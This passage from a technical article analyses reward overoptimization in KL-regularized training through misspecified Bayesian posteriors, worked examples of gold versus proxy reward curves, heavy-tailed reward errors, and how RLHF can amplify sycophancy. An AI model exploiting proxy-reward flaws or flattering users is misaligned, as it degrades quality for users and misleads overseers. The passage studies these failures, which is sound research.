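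Convexity helps because a convex set contains every mixture of its members. A posterior adds up the evidence for a set of hypotheses by averaging the likelihood of the data over the set. That average is a product of predictions, one for each observation, and each prediction is a mixture of the hypotheses in the set, weighted by how well they have predicted so far. When all the members of a convex set are worse than the closest distribution by some margin, these mixtures are too, and Ramamoorthi and colleagues prove that the posterior probability of the set goes to zero.

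When a model isn't convex, a mixture of bad hypotheses can predict better than the best single hypothesis. An equal mixture of the 20% and 80% coins gives heads a probability of one half, the same as the fair coin, so its KL divergence is zero, compared with 0.22 nats for each coin alone. With only two coins the advantage is brief, because the random walk soon carries the posterior away from 50:50. A model with many more hypotheses can keep the advantage for much longer.

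Most models with a few parameters are not convex either. For example, the set of normal distributions isn't convex, because a mixture of two of them can have two peaks. *Posterior consistency in misspecified models for i.n.i.d response* (Sriram and Ramamoorthi, 2014) proves concentration for such models by assuming, instead of convexity, that the expected likelihood ratios change continuously with the parameters and that the parameters lie in a closed, bounded range. Failures of convergence therefore occur mostly in very large models.

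### The linear-regression experiment

Grünwald and van Ommen found such a failure in linear regression, when predicting a number Y from up to 50 inputs, X_1 to X_50. The posterior covers 51 models, where model k uses the first k inputs, for k from 0 to 50. Each model assumes that Y is a weighted sum of its inputs plus normally distributed noise with the same variance for every data point.

In the control experiment this was correct. The inputs were independent standard normal variables, and Y was 0.1 · (X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + X_4) plus noise with variance 1/40. In the other experiment, each data point had a 50% chance of having all its inputs and Y exactly zero. Otherwise it came from the same formula, but with a noise variance of 1/20.

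The average noise variance was therefore still 1/40, and in both experiments the closest distribution in the model had that variance and four weights of 0.1. The model's only wrong assumption was that the noise was constant. The extra points at zero look harmless because they lie exactly on the line that the method should find.

In the published version of the same paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) report averages over 30 runs. When the model was correct, the ordinary posterior performed very well, and allowing 100 inputs instead of 50 made almost no difference. When the noise assumption was wrong, the posterior moved to models with far too many inputs. The 2014 version reports that the posterior's squared prediction error was roughly three times the lowest achievable until about 100 data points. The posterior was also overconfident, implying smaller errors than it made.

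The posterior eventually recovered with 50 possible inputs, but it needed much more data to reach the same accuracy with 100. This suggests that it would never recover with unlimited inputs, although the experiments cannot prove that. Grünwald and Langford (2007) had proved that the posterior can fail permanently in a more artificial classification problem.

Barron proved that predictions averaged over the posterior do almost as well, in total log-likelihood, as the closest distribution in the model. This holds even when the model is wrong, provided that the prior puts enough probability near that distribution. A posterior that stays far from the closest distribution must therefore be predicting at least as well by mixing distributions, as the two coins suggested.

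In the experiment, the mixture predicted better, and after about 90 data points it was ahead by more than 30 nats. Under the model and prior together, a lead that large had a probability below e^−30, or about one in ten trillion. Grünwald and van Ommen call this **hypercompression**, because a higher log-likelihood corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data.

The mixture gained its lead at the zero points, where it predicted Y with much less spread than the closest distribution does. Half the data fell exactly where it predicted. That gain outweighed the losses on the other points, where it predicted poorly. No single distribution in the model could have done this, since each has the same noise variance everywhere.

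The authors call their setup "admittedly very 'evilly chosen'", but the result doesn't depend on its finer details. A uniform prior over the models gave indistinguishable results, and when the easy points varied slightly instead of being exactly zero, the effect was smaller but still present. They propose a repair, SafeBayes, which down-weights the likelihood.

Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification bad if some mixture of the distributions in the model is closer to the truth than any single one of them, and benign otherwise. Bad misspecification makes hypercompression possible but doesn't guarantee it. They conclude in the supplementary material to their 2017 paper that, for independent observations, a posterior can fail to concentrate on the closest distribution only if the prior gives too little probability to that distribution's neighborhood or if mixtures predict at least as well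 as that distribution does.

### What the width of the posterior measures

Even when a posterior concentrates where the theorems predict, its width can be a misleading measure of its accuracy. For a correct and reasonably smooth model with a few parameters, the **Bernstein–von Mises theorem** guarantees that the posterior approaches a normal distribution centered on the maximum likelihood estimate. That distribution's width matches the estimate's sampling error, so an interval with 95% posterior probability contains the true value about 95% of the time.

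Kleijn and van der Vaart proved a version of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem for wrong models in 2012. The posterior still approaches a normal distribution whose width shrinks like 1/√n, but the width no longer has to match the sampling error.

In Miller's version, the variance of the posterior for a single parameter approaches 1/(n · H), where H is the curvature of the expected negative log-likelihood at the pseudo-true value. The variance of the maximum likelihood estimate across samples is about J/(n · H²), where J is the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood for one observation. The two variances match when the model is correct, because J then equals H, but they generally differ when the model is wrong.

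Suppose an analyst estimates a mean and assumes the data are normal with variance 1, but the variance is really 4. Then H = 1 and J = 4. With 100 observations, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1, but the estimate has a standard error of 0.2. The analyst's 95% intervals contain the true mean only 67% of the time, at any sample size. If the variance were really 1/4, the intervals would be too wide and almost always contain the mean.

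Counting the same data more than once has a similar effect. If the analyst uses the right variance but enters every observation twice, the posterior variance halves, although the repeated data contain no new information. The 95% intervals then contain the true mean 83% of the time. Miller notes a related problem with composite likelihoods, which multiply the probabilities of different parts of the data even when those parts are not independent. The resulting intervals usually have the wrong coverage unless the analyst adjusts them.

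These intervals at least have the right center. With the misrecorded coin, the pseudo-true value itself is wrong. Suppose the analyst starts with a flat prior over the chance of heads and trusts the record. After 300 tosses, the posterior is centered near 2/3 with a standard deviation of 0.027, so the true value of 1/2 is about 6 standard deviations away. After 30,000 tosses, it is about 61 standard deviations away. The posterior's width correctly measures the uncertainty about the *recorded* frequency of heads, but the analyst wants to know the coin's actual chance of heads.

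### Closest for which purpose?

A wrong model can still give the right answer to the question someone cares about. With normally distributed noise of variance σ², the expected negative log-likelihood of a linear model is

(mean squared error) / (2σ²) + ½ · ln(2πσ²).

For any fixed σ, the distribution closest in KL divergence therefore also has the smallest squared error. Grünwald and van Ommen call a goal like minimizing squared error **KL-associated**. This link between KL divergence and squared error is why assuming normal noise often does little harm. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that, under suitable conditions, a Bayesian who assumes normal noise still learns the correct regression function when the noise has some other distribution.

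Sriram and Ramamoorthi consider an asymmetric Laplace likelihood, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of a central point, at rates that can differ. Almost no real data follow this distribution, but the pseudo-true value of its central point is a quantile of the true distribution, such as the median or the 90th percentile. The rates determine which quantile. Under mild conditions, the posterior concentrates on that quantile whatever the true distribution is.

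A posterior can concentrate on the wrong answer for the user's purpose when the likelihood serves a different one. Grünwald and van Ommen give the example of a user who wants to minimize absolute error but assumes normal noise. The posterior then concentrates on the mean, when the user needs the median. They know of no general way to make one posterior concentrate on the best answer for several unrelated purposes, since the best answers may differ.

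The difference can be large when the data are lopsided. Suppose nine parcels in ten arrive about 1 day late and the tenth arrives about 21 days late. The mean delay is 3 days and the median is 1. An analyst assumes that delays follow a normal distribution with the correct variance, 36, and starts with a normal prior for the mean delay that is centered on 0 and has variance 0.9. If exactly one parcel in ten is very late in each sample, the posterior mean after n parcels is 3n/(n + 40). Using it to predict the delay of the next parcel gives these errors:

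| Parcels observed | Predicted delay (days) | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 1 | 40 | 2.0 |
| 80 | 2 | 37 | 2.8 |
| 400 | 2.7 | 36.1 | 3.4 |
| No limit | 3 | 36 | 3.6 |

The squared error falls with every row, because under a normal likelihood a smaller KL divergence means a smaller squared error. The absolute error is lowest after 20 parcels, when the prediction has moved only a third of the way to its pseudo-true value. With unlimited data, the absolute error is higher than it was before the analyst saw any parcels.

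## What does the policy concentrate on as optimization pressure grows?

In KL-regularized training, the optimization pressure λ has the same role as the number of parcels in the delivery example. With enough pressure, the tilted policy gives only the highest-scoring answers that the base policy can produce.

### The limit of high pressure

Let y* be the answer with the highest proxy reward among those that the base policy can give. For any other answer y, the normalizing constant Z cancels from the ratio of the two probabilities:

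π_λ(y) / π_λ(y*) = [ π0(y) / π0(y*) ] · exp( −λ · [r(y*) − r(y)] ).

If y scores below y*, this ratio goes to zero as λ grows. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) uses this limit to prove that the policy's probability concentrates entirely on y* when there are finitely many answers and one scores strictly highest. If several answers tie for the highest score, the odds between them don't change as λ grows, so in the limit they share all the probability in the same proportions as under the base policy.

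How fast this happens depends on two numbers. Let m be the base probability of the top-scoring answers, and let Δ be the gap in proxy reward between them and the next best. The total probability of all other answers is then at most

[(1 − m)/m] · exp(−λ · Δ).

Halving the gap doubles the λ needed to reach a given level of concentration. Making the top answers rarer matters less, because the required λ depends on m only through its logarithm.

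In the limit, each top-scoring answer is 1/m times as probable as it was under the base policy, so K approaches −ln m and never exceeds it. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a counterpart for Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL divergence as a limiting case. It shows that once the permitted divergence reaches −ln m, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answers.

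They add that this rarely happens in continuous problems, where the top-scoring set usually has probability zero. Long answers come close to that case, since the best-scoring one may have a base probability below e^−1000. Concentrating on it would require K above 1000, and training would stop long before then, so in practice the policy shifts toward answers that score slightly lower but are far more common. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing among sampled answers, uses scores between 0 and 1 and assumes that the chance of a score within u of the ceiling is about u^(1/κ), where κ varies by prompt. Under that assumption, the tilted policy's average distance from the ceiling is about 1/(κλ) at high λ, and K grows like (1/κ) · ln λ. K therefore has no upper limit, but each doubling of λ adds only a fixed amount.

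### Three responses

Gans gives an example in which the proxy reward is 60% gold reward and 40% a spurious feature that the preference data happened to reward:

| Response | Base probability | Gold reward | Spurious feature | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

A developer who checked this proxy on the base policy's answers would be pleased with it, because its correlation with gold reward is 0.88. Gans works out the starting point and the limit. The formula for the tilted policy gives the values in between:

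| λ | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Mean proxy | Mean gold | K (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.771 | 0.190 | 0.038 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 29 | 0.917 | 0.016 | 0.067 | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.622 | 0.850 | 0.70 |
| 160 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.630 | 0.650 | 1.62 |
| 200 | 0.310 | 0.000 | 0.690 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |
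| No limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.91 |

Gold reward rises and then falls because the two gaps in proxy reward differ in size. Response 1 scores 0.14 above response 2, so response 2 quickly disappears, which raises gold reward. Response 3 scores only 0.02 above response 1, so it gains on response 1 seven times more slowly than response 1 gains on response 2. Response 3 also starts out 24.5 times less likely than response 1, and the two become equally likely when 0.02 · λ = ln 24.5, at λ of about 160. Gold reward falls below its starting value before that, near λ = 121.

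The limit is very sensitive to the score of one rare response. If response 3 had scored 0.61 instead of 0.64, the policy would have converged on response 1 and gold reward would have risen to 0.9. The lower score would reduce the mean proxy reward under the base policy by only 0.0006.

Best-of-n also concentrates on response 3 as n grows, but the rate doesn't depend on the size of response 3's lead in proxy reward. It returns response 3 whenever at least one of the n draws is response 3, and the chance of that first exceeds one half at n = 35. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that best-of-n depends on proxy rewards only through their ranking. If response 3 led by 0.002 instead of 0.02, the tilted policy would need λ of about 1,600 to give it half the probability, while best-of-n would still need 35 draws.

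### How much of the statistical theorem carries over

Most of the work in proving Berk's theorem on misspecified posteriors, and its later extensions, goes into controlling random data. In the tilted policy the exponent is λ times one fixed score, so there is nothing to average. Miller's version of the theorem still applies, since it requires no data, but its conditions become trivial for a finite set of answers. The ratio above is already a complete proof. (Mathematicians would call it an elementary case of Laplace's method, which approximates a sum of exponentials by its largest term.)

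Without data, the strange behavior of misspecified posteriors disappears. Two answers with equal proxy rewards keep their odds under the base policy at every λ, whereas the posterior over two equally wrong coins swung from near-certainty of one to near-certainty of the other. Hypercompression cannot occur either, because it requires a mixture of hypotheses to predict a sequence of observations.

One can still construct a pseudo-true value. Suppose, as before, that independent judges accept answer y with probability exp(r(y) − r(y*)), and that all of them have accepted. The KL divergence from this unanimous record to the hypothesis y is r(y*) − r(y), which is zero for y* and positive for any lower-scoring answer. So the theorem holds formally, with unanimous acceptance as the "true" distribution and y* as the pseudo-true value. But the developer creates that record by choosing λ, and the hypothesis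 closest to this "truth" is simply the highest-scoring answer.

The Bayesian description adds an interpretation to the algebra. Raising λ amounts to counting the same judgment again, and the base policy acts as a prior that can delay a wrong conclusion but not prevent it. This interpretation also makes the statisticians' remedies worth trying. It doesn't explain why the highest-scoring answer should be bad, and for that we have to look at how selection interacts with errors.

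### The winner's curse

Suppose someone estimates the value of three options, all of which are really worth 0, with independent errors that follow a standard normal distribution. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three has an expected value of 0.85. The option with the highest estimate probably ranks first partly because of a favorable error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this effect, which is related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. The expected gap between the chosen option's estimate and its true value shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. This still holds after Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of the paper's simulated figures.

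Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods before relying on them. When values and errors are normally distributed, this pulls every estimate toward the overall average. If all the estimates are equally noisy, their order stays the same, so the decision maker picks the same option but expects less from it.

The winner's curse therefore explains why proxy reward overstates the gains from optimization, but not why gold reward falls. The person choosing among three worthless options is disappointed but no worse off. For gold reward to fall, the proxy must overestimate low-quality responses more than good ones, or its errors must have very heavy tails.

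### When errors are independent of quality

Write the proxy reward as gold reward plus an error, r = g + x, and suppose that under the base policy the error is independent of the gold reward. The tilting factor then splits in two:

exp(λ · r) = exp(λ · g) · exp(λ · x).

The average of the second factor is the same at every level of gold reward, so it cancels when we divide by Z. This leaves the base distribution of gold reward tilted by exp(λ · g), exactly as if the proxy had been perfect. Mean gold reward therefore never falls as λ rises. However, the policy also moves toward answers with high errors, which uses up K without raising gold reward.

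If the errors are not independent, the second factor becomes the average of exp(λ · x) among answers with gold reward g. Gans derives this formula for a reward with a spurious component. The factor can be larger for bad answers than for good ones, as in the three-response example, where the response with the lowest gold reward has by far the largest error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a related result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for gold reward with no upper limit. If the gold reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, mean gold reward goes to infinity as λ grows. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(at) · P(X > t) goes to infinity for every a > 0, and light-tailed otherwise.

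Their theorem needs a qualification in the borderline case, where the error's upper tail shrinks like e^(−t/b). This tail counts as light, but the average of exp(λ · x) is finite only for λ below 1/b, so no tilted policy exists beyond that pressure. If gold reward has a thinner tail, its mean tends to a finite value as λ approaches 1/b. Gui and colleagues find that mean gold reward under best-of-n levels off at the same value when gold reward is bounded and the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has tails of this kind.

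### Heavy-tailed errors

With heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can have a mean proxy reward as high as one likes at a K as close to zero as one likes. Their construction picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of answers that score above it to c/t. Those answers contribute at least c to the mean reward, since c/t times t is c. The cost in K is roughly

(c/t) · ln( (c/t) / P(X > t) ).

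For a heavy tail, −ln P(X > t) grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero. The table shows the cost for c = 10 when P(X > t) = 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed, and when the rewards follow a standard normal distribution:

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | K, heavy tail | K, normal tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 5,000,000 |

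In the last row, one answer in 100,000 supplies the entire gain in proxy reward, and the rest are almost unchanged. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if gold reward is light-tailed, its mean returns to the base policy's as K goes to zero. The proxy reward can therefore be very large while people notice no improvement. They call this **catastrophic Goodhart**, after the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

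The Bayesian account does not apply when r is heavy-tailed, because the normalizing constant Z is infinite for every positive λ and so there is no posterior. The imaginary judge also fails, because rewards without an upper limit cannot be converted into acceptance probabilities. The training objective has no maximum either. Kwa and colleagues point out that the low-K policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that which one training finds would depend on the training dynamics. A bounded reward avoids the problem because it keeps Z finite.

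A language model with a limit on answer length has finitely many possible answers, so its rewards are bounded and Z is finite. But the posterior can still concentrate abruptly on one answer. Suppose one answer in a billion has a proxy reward of 1,000 and all the others score 0. At λ = 0.015 the tilted policy gives that answer 0.3% of the time, and at λ = 0.025 it gives it 99% of the time. A developer who raised λ gradually would have little warning.

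Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence of order above 1, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. For a wide class of heavy tails, limiting this divergence also limits how far mean proxy reward can rise, but it doesn't guarantee that the gold reward improves.

Selecting answers by a threshold gives similar results. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of gold reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail than gold reward does, the average gold reward among answers scoring above a threshold t returns to its base value as t rises. An extreme score is then almost certainly due to an extreme error, so it carries hardly any information about quality.

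Gui and colleagues prove the same for best-of-n with bounded gold reward. In their simulations with Student t errors, gold reward fell within 512 draws when the error distribution had 6 or fewer degrees of freedom (fewer means heavier tails). At 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 draws, although in theory it must eventually fall.

### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

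In a 2024 paper, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models that were modest even by the standards of the time. One, built on Pythia 1.4B, gave random strings of tokens scores that were roughly normally distributed. The other, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, but the distribution of its scores on 30,000 random strings was ambiguous.

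They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference policy and raised the mean reward by less than 0.03. They concluded that the rewards looked light-tailed, but acknowledged that the search covered a tiny part of the space of possible sequences.

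Later measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) sampled 5,000 continuations of each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2. The scores had an upper tail close to that of a normal distribution. Zhang and colleagues say that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. They had to raise scores to powers of up to 10 to create heavy tails for their experiments.

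In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) fitted several distributions to the scores of correct answers to mathematics problems. For one reward model, a light-tailed skewed normal passed a goodness-of-fit test on 74% of problems and a heavier-tailed skewed t passed on 81%. These results don't settle whether the scores have a light or heavy tail.

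Sampling also can't settle whether the tail is heavy or light. The tail-shape parameter is positive for heavy tails and zero for exponential ones. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives the standard error for a common estimate of this parameter. With 100 observations beyond the threshold, the standard error is about 0.1 even under ideal conditions, so a mildly heavy tail is hard to tell from a light one. Random samples also miss the answers that matter most at high optimization pressure. We can expect 16,000 draws to include answers with probabilities down to about e^−9.7, but a policy at K = 20 nats can concentrate on answers with a total base probability of e^−20, or about two in a billion.

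### Light tails are not enough

Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality would never make gold reward fall, yet Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues conclude that errors in real reward models probably depend on quality, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

The dependence can be subtle. Suppose the error averages zero at every level of gold reward and is normally distributed, but with a variance σ²(g) that changes with g. The tilted policy then multiplies the base probability of each level of gold reward by

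exp( λ · g + λ² · σ²(g) / 2 ).

The first term dominates at low pressure, so gold reward matters most. As pressure grows, the squared term comes to dominate, and the policy moves to the answers on which the proxy is noisiest. If the proxy is noisiest on bad answers, gold reward rises and then falls, even though the proxy is unbiased and every tail is light. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n likewise converges on the gold reward level at which proxy scores are noisiest. In one of their simulations, this happened even though the proxy ranked 83% of answer pairs correctly.

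Yano and colleagues found signs of this pattern in six current reward models, using 10,000 answers to each problem. Correct answers scored higher on average, but wrong answers' scores had a larger variance in 16 of 18 combinations of reward model, dataset and answering model. If the scores in those 16 combinations were normally distributed, best-of-n would choose a wrong answer almost every time once n was large enough.

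Accuracy may start to fall too late to matter. By their approximation, if wrong answers score 3 points lower on average than correct ones but have a standard deviation 0.5 larger, they catch up after about e^18 draws, or 66 million. For the four reward models with full tabulated results, average accuracy was still rising at 8,192 draws. Some of the extra variance in wrong answers' scores may also be harmless, since for the stronger of two language models it came mostly with a longer tail of low scores.

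Gui and colleagues measured the quality of top-scoring answers in 65 combinations of reward model and task, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of them, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in code generation. The reward model InternLM2-7B did worst: its top choice among 32 programs was correct 17 percentage points less often than a random choice.

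## What curve does the theory predict?

For the tilted policy, two short formulas determine how gold reward changes as optimization continues. Write E_λ[f] for the average of any quantity f over the tilted policy's answers. By the definition of that policy,

E_λ[f] = E_0[ f · exp(λ · r) ] / Z.

Differentiating with respect to λ brings down a factor of r in the numerator, and the change in Z subtracts the average of r. The result is

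dE_λ[f]/dλ = E_λ[f · r] − E_λ[f] · E_λ[r] = Cov_λ(f, r).

Setting f = g in the formula gives the rate at which mean gold reward changes, Cov_λ(g, r), which is positive when gold and proxy reward tend to be high together. Setting f = r gives the rate for mean proxy reward, which is the variance Var_λ(r) and so is never negative.

The formula for K follows from the same steps. The log of how much more probable an answer has become is λ · r − ln Z, so K = λ · E_λ[r] − ln Z. The derivative of ln Z is E_λ[r], which cancels one term and leaves

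dK/dλ = λ · Var_λ(r).

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) proves both identities. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) had already noted one consequence: the proxy improves while the true value stalls or falls wherever their covariance under the tilted distribution is zero or negative.

Dividing one rate by the other gives the gain per nat. Each extra nat buys β of proxy reward, and it buys

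β · Cov_λ(g, r) / Var_λ(r)

of gold reward. The fraction is the slope of the straight line that best predicts gold reward from proxy reward among the answers the policy currently gives. Gold reward peaks when that slope reaches zero.

### Where the curve turns

The covariance is also a sum over pairs of answers. Each pair contributes

π_λ(y) · π_λ(y′) · [g(y) − g(y′)] · [r(y) − r(y′)],

which is positive if the proxy ranks the two answers correctly and negative if it ranks them wrongly. In the egg example, the proxy is right that the full answer beats the terse one, but wrong to put the padded answer above the other two. The contributions change with λ as follows:

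| λ | Terse and full | Terse and padded | Full and padded | Covariance | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.248 | −0.007 | −0.005 | 0.236 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.179 | −0.006 | −0.014 | 0.159 | 0.65 |
| 2.9 | 0.033 | −0.002 | −0.031 | 0.000 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.000 | −0.047 | −0.046 | 0.68 |

Optimization removes terse answers, and with them the comparison that the proxy gets right. The remaining answers are mostly full or padded, and the proxy ranks these two kinds in the wrong order. The proxy never changes, but it becomes a worse guide because the policy now gives different answers.

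The correlation between g and r under the base policy therefore doesn't determine where the curve turns. It is 0.83 in the egg example and 0.88 in Gans's three-response example, and gold reward falls in both. With the normally distributed rewards below, the correlation can be as low as 0.1 and gold reward never falls. A developer who measures the correlation on the base policy's answers learns only how the curve starts.

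A different covariance determines when the gains are gone altogether. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that the total change in any bounded quantity g since the start of optimization is

E_λ[g] − E_0[g] = Cov_0( g, exp(λ · r) ) / Z.

This covariance is under the base policy, but with the exponential of the reward, which gives rare high scores more weight as λ grows. In the egg example, the covariance reaches zero at a λ of about 10.3, where mean gold reward is back at 0.44.

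Shapira and colleagues apply the formula to sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief. Sycophantic answers become more common than under the base policy if the average of exp(λ · r) is higher among them than among answers that correct the user. At low λ, this amounts to comparing average rewards. At high λ, a few very high scores can reverse the result. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 99% of sycophantic answers score 0 and 1% score 3. Sycophancy is then rarer than under the base policy until λ reaches about 1.6, and more common after that.

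Tilting changes an answer's probability only through its proxy reward, so answers with the same proxy reward keep their relative frequencies. Let h(r) be the average gold reward of the base policy's answers that have proxy reward r. Choi and colleagues point out that Cov_λ(g, r) then equals Cov_λ(h(r), r). If h never decreases as r increases, every pair of proxy rewards contributes zero or more to this covariance, so gold reward cannot fall at any λ. Overoptimization therefore requires a range of proxy rewards over which the average gold reward falls as proxy reward rises.

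These formulas are for one prompt. A developer normally uses one λ for all prompts and averages the results, so the average curve turns where the average covariance is zero. At that λ, some prompts may be past their peaks while others are still improving.

### The start of the curve

At low pressure, a few properties of the base policy are enough to predict the curve. Write σ_r for the standard deviation of r under the base policy and z = (r − E_0[r])/σ_r for the standardized proxy reward. Write ĝ for gold reward minus its mean. Expanding both gold reward and K in powers of s = λ · σ_r gives

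gain in gold reward = E_0[ĝ · z] · s + ½ · E_0[ĝ · z²] · s² + …

K = ½ · s² + ⅓ · E_0[z³] · s³ + …

Solving the series for K gives s = √(2K) − ⅔ · E_0[z³] · K + …, and substituting that into the series for the gain gives the law of Choi and colleagues,

gain = A · √K + B · K,

with an error that shrinks like K^(3/2) as K goes to zero. The coefficients are

A = √2 · E_0[ĝ · z] = √2 · Cov_0(g, r)/σ_r

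B = E_0[ĝ · z²] − ⅔ · E_0[ĝ · z] · E_0[z³].

A is the product of √2, the correlation between the two rewards, and the standard deviation of the gold reward. It measures how much quality increases with score on average.

B measures how the curve bends. The term E_0[ĝ · z²] is positive if answers with unusually high or low scores tend to be better than average, and negative if they tend to be worse. The rest of B corrects for skewness. If the proxy has a long tail of high scores, the same λ gives a larger K, so a positively aligned proxy gains less gold reward per nat.

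Choi and colleagues calculate these terms for human coherence ratings of 1,600 summaries. With GPT-4o's scores as the proxy, the extremes contribute −0.153 and the skewness correction +0.080, so B is −0.073. With ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap, B is +0.020, so the curve would bend in the opposite direction.

The law also explains why mean reward grew roughly in proportion to √K in earlier experiments, such as those of Bai and colleagues (2022). Setting g = r in the formulas gives a proxy gain of

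σ_r · √(2K) + ⅓ · σ_r · E_0[z³] · K.

At first, reward grows in proportion to λ and K in proportion to λ², so reward grows like √K. This follows from the tilted policy and assumes nothing about language models beyond finite moments.

For the egg question, A is 0.593 and B is −0.047. The law is very accurate at first and then fails:

| λ | K (nats) | True gain in gold reward | Gain predicted by A · √K + B · K |
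|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 2.9 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 2.28 | −0.47 | 0.79 |

Extending the law beyond small K would put the peak at K = A²/(4B²), about 41 nats. The real peak is at 0.56 nats, and K cannot exceed 3.0 in this example because padded answers have a base probability of 0.05. The law does not predict the fall after the real peak because A and B are averages over the base policy, in which padded answers are rare.

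Choi and colleagues claim only that a negative B signals that gains are starting to level off, not that gold reward will eventually fall. Their main tests stop at K = 0.10 and some others go up to 0.20, while even best-of-2 normally uses 0.19 nats.

### Normally distributed rewards

If g and r are jointly normal under the base policy, the law is exact at every K. Tilting a joint normal distribution by exp(λ · r) moves its center but leaves its variances and covariance unchanged. Mean gold reward therefore rises by λ · Cov_0(g, r), while K equals ½ · λ² · σ_r². Eliminating λ gives

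gain = ρ · σ · √(2K),

where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards and σ is the standard deviation of gold reward. B is zero because all its terms are zero for normal distributions.

The curve keeps rising for any positive ρ, and a poor proxy only slows the rise. Raising gold reward by one standard deviation takes 1/(2ρ²) nats, which is 0.5 nats for a perfect proxy, 2 nats when ρ = 0.5 and 50 nats when ρ = 0.1. If ρ is negative, gold reward falls from the start, so no value of ρ produces a curve that rises and then falls.

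This holds even when the proxy's error is correlated with quality, as long as the two are jointly normal. In that case h is a straight line, so a given increase in score predicts the same change in quality at the top as anywhere else. Overoptimization therefore requires the relationship between score and quality to change as scores rise, as it does when a length bonus adds little to the scores of ordinary answers but a lot to those of very long ones.

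Gui and colleagues show which independent errors can make h fall. If the logarithm of the error's density is concave, as it is for normal, logistic and Laplace errors, h never falls, whatever the distribution of gold reward. For any other smooth, everywhere-positive error density, they prove that h falls somewhere for some distribution of gold reward with only two possible values.

A fall in h is necessary for overoptimization but not sufficient. Under the tilted policy, if the proxy's errors are independent of gold reward and Z is finite, gold reward never falls, whatever the errors' distribution, because their effect cancels. The same guarantee doesn't hold for best-of-n, so the two methods can give different curves from the same proxy.

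### Exact gains without small K

The proxy reward's own curve has an exact formula at any pressure. Recall that r = β · ln(π_λ/π0) + β · ln Z. Averaging this over the tilted policy gives β · KL(π_λ ‖ π0) + β · ln Z, while averaging it over the base policy gives −β · KL(π0 ‖ π_λ) + β · ln Z. The difference is the gain in proxy reward:

E_λ[r] − E_0[r] = β · [ KL(π_λ ‖ π0) + KL(π0 ‖ π_λ) ].

The sum in brackets is the **Jeffreys divergence**. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves this result and describes it as the limit of what alignment can achieve. No policy with the same K can have a higher mean proxy reward than the tilted policy, because it would then score higher on the objective that the tilted policy maximizes. The formula is therefore an upper bound for best-of-n and every training algorithm.

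In the egg example at λ = 1, the two divergences are 0.137 and 0.151. Their sum, 0.288, is the increase in mean proxy reward from 0.660 to 0.948. For a normally distributed reward, the divergences are equal and the formula reduces to σ_r · √(2K). Mroueh and Nitsure had earlier proved only an upper bound proportional to √K, for rewards with sufficiently light tails.

This ceiling applies to the proxy reward and doesn't prevent gold reward from falling. For gold reward, Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare two policies trained at the same λ, one on the gold reward and the other on the proxy. Write π* for the policy trained on gold reward and x = r − g for the proxy's error. The policy trained on the proxy is proportional to π0 · exp(λ · g) · exp(λ · x), so it is π* tilted again by the error. Their formula for the shortfall can then be written as

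E_π*[g] − E_λ[g] = −Cov_π*( g, exp(λ · x) ) / E_π*[ exp(λ · x) ].

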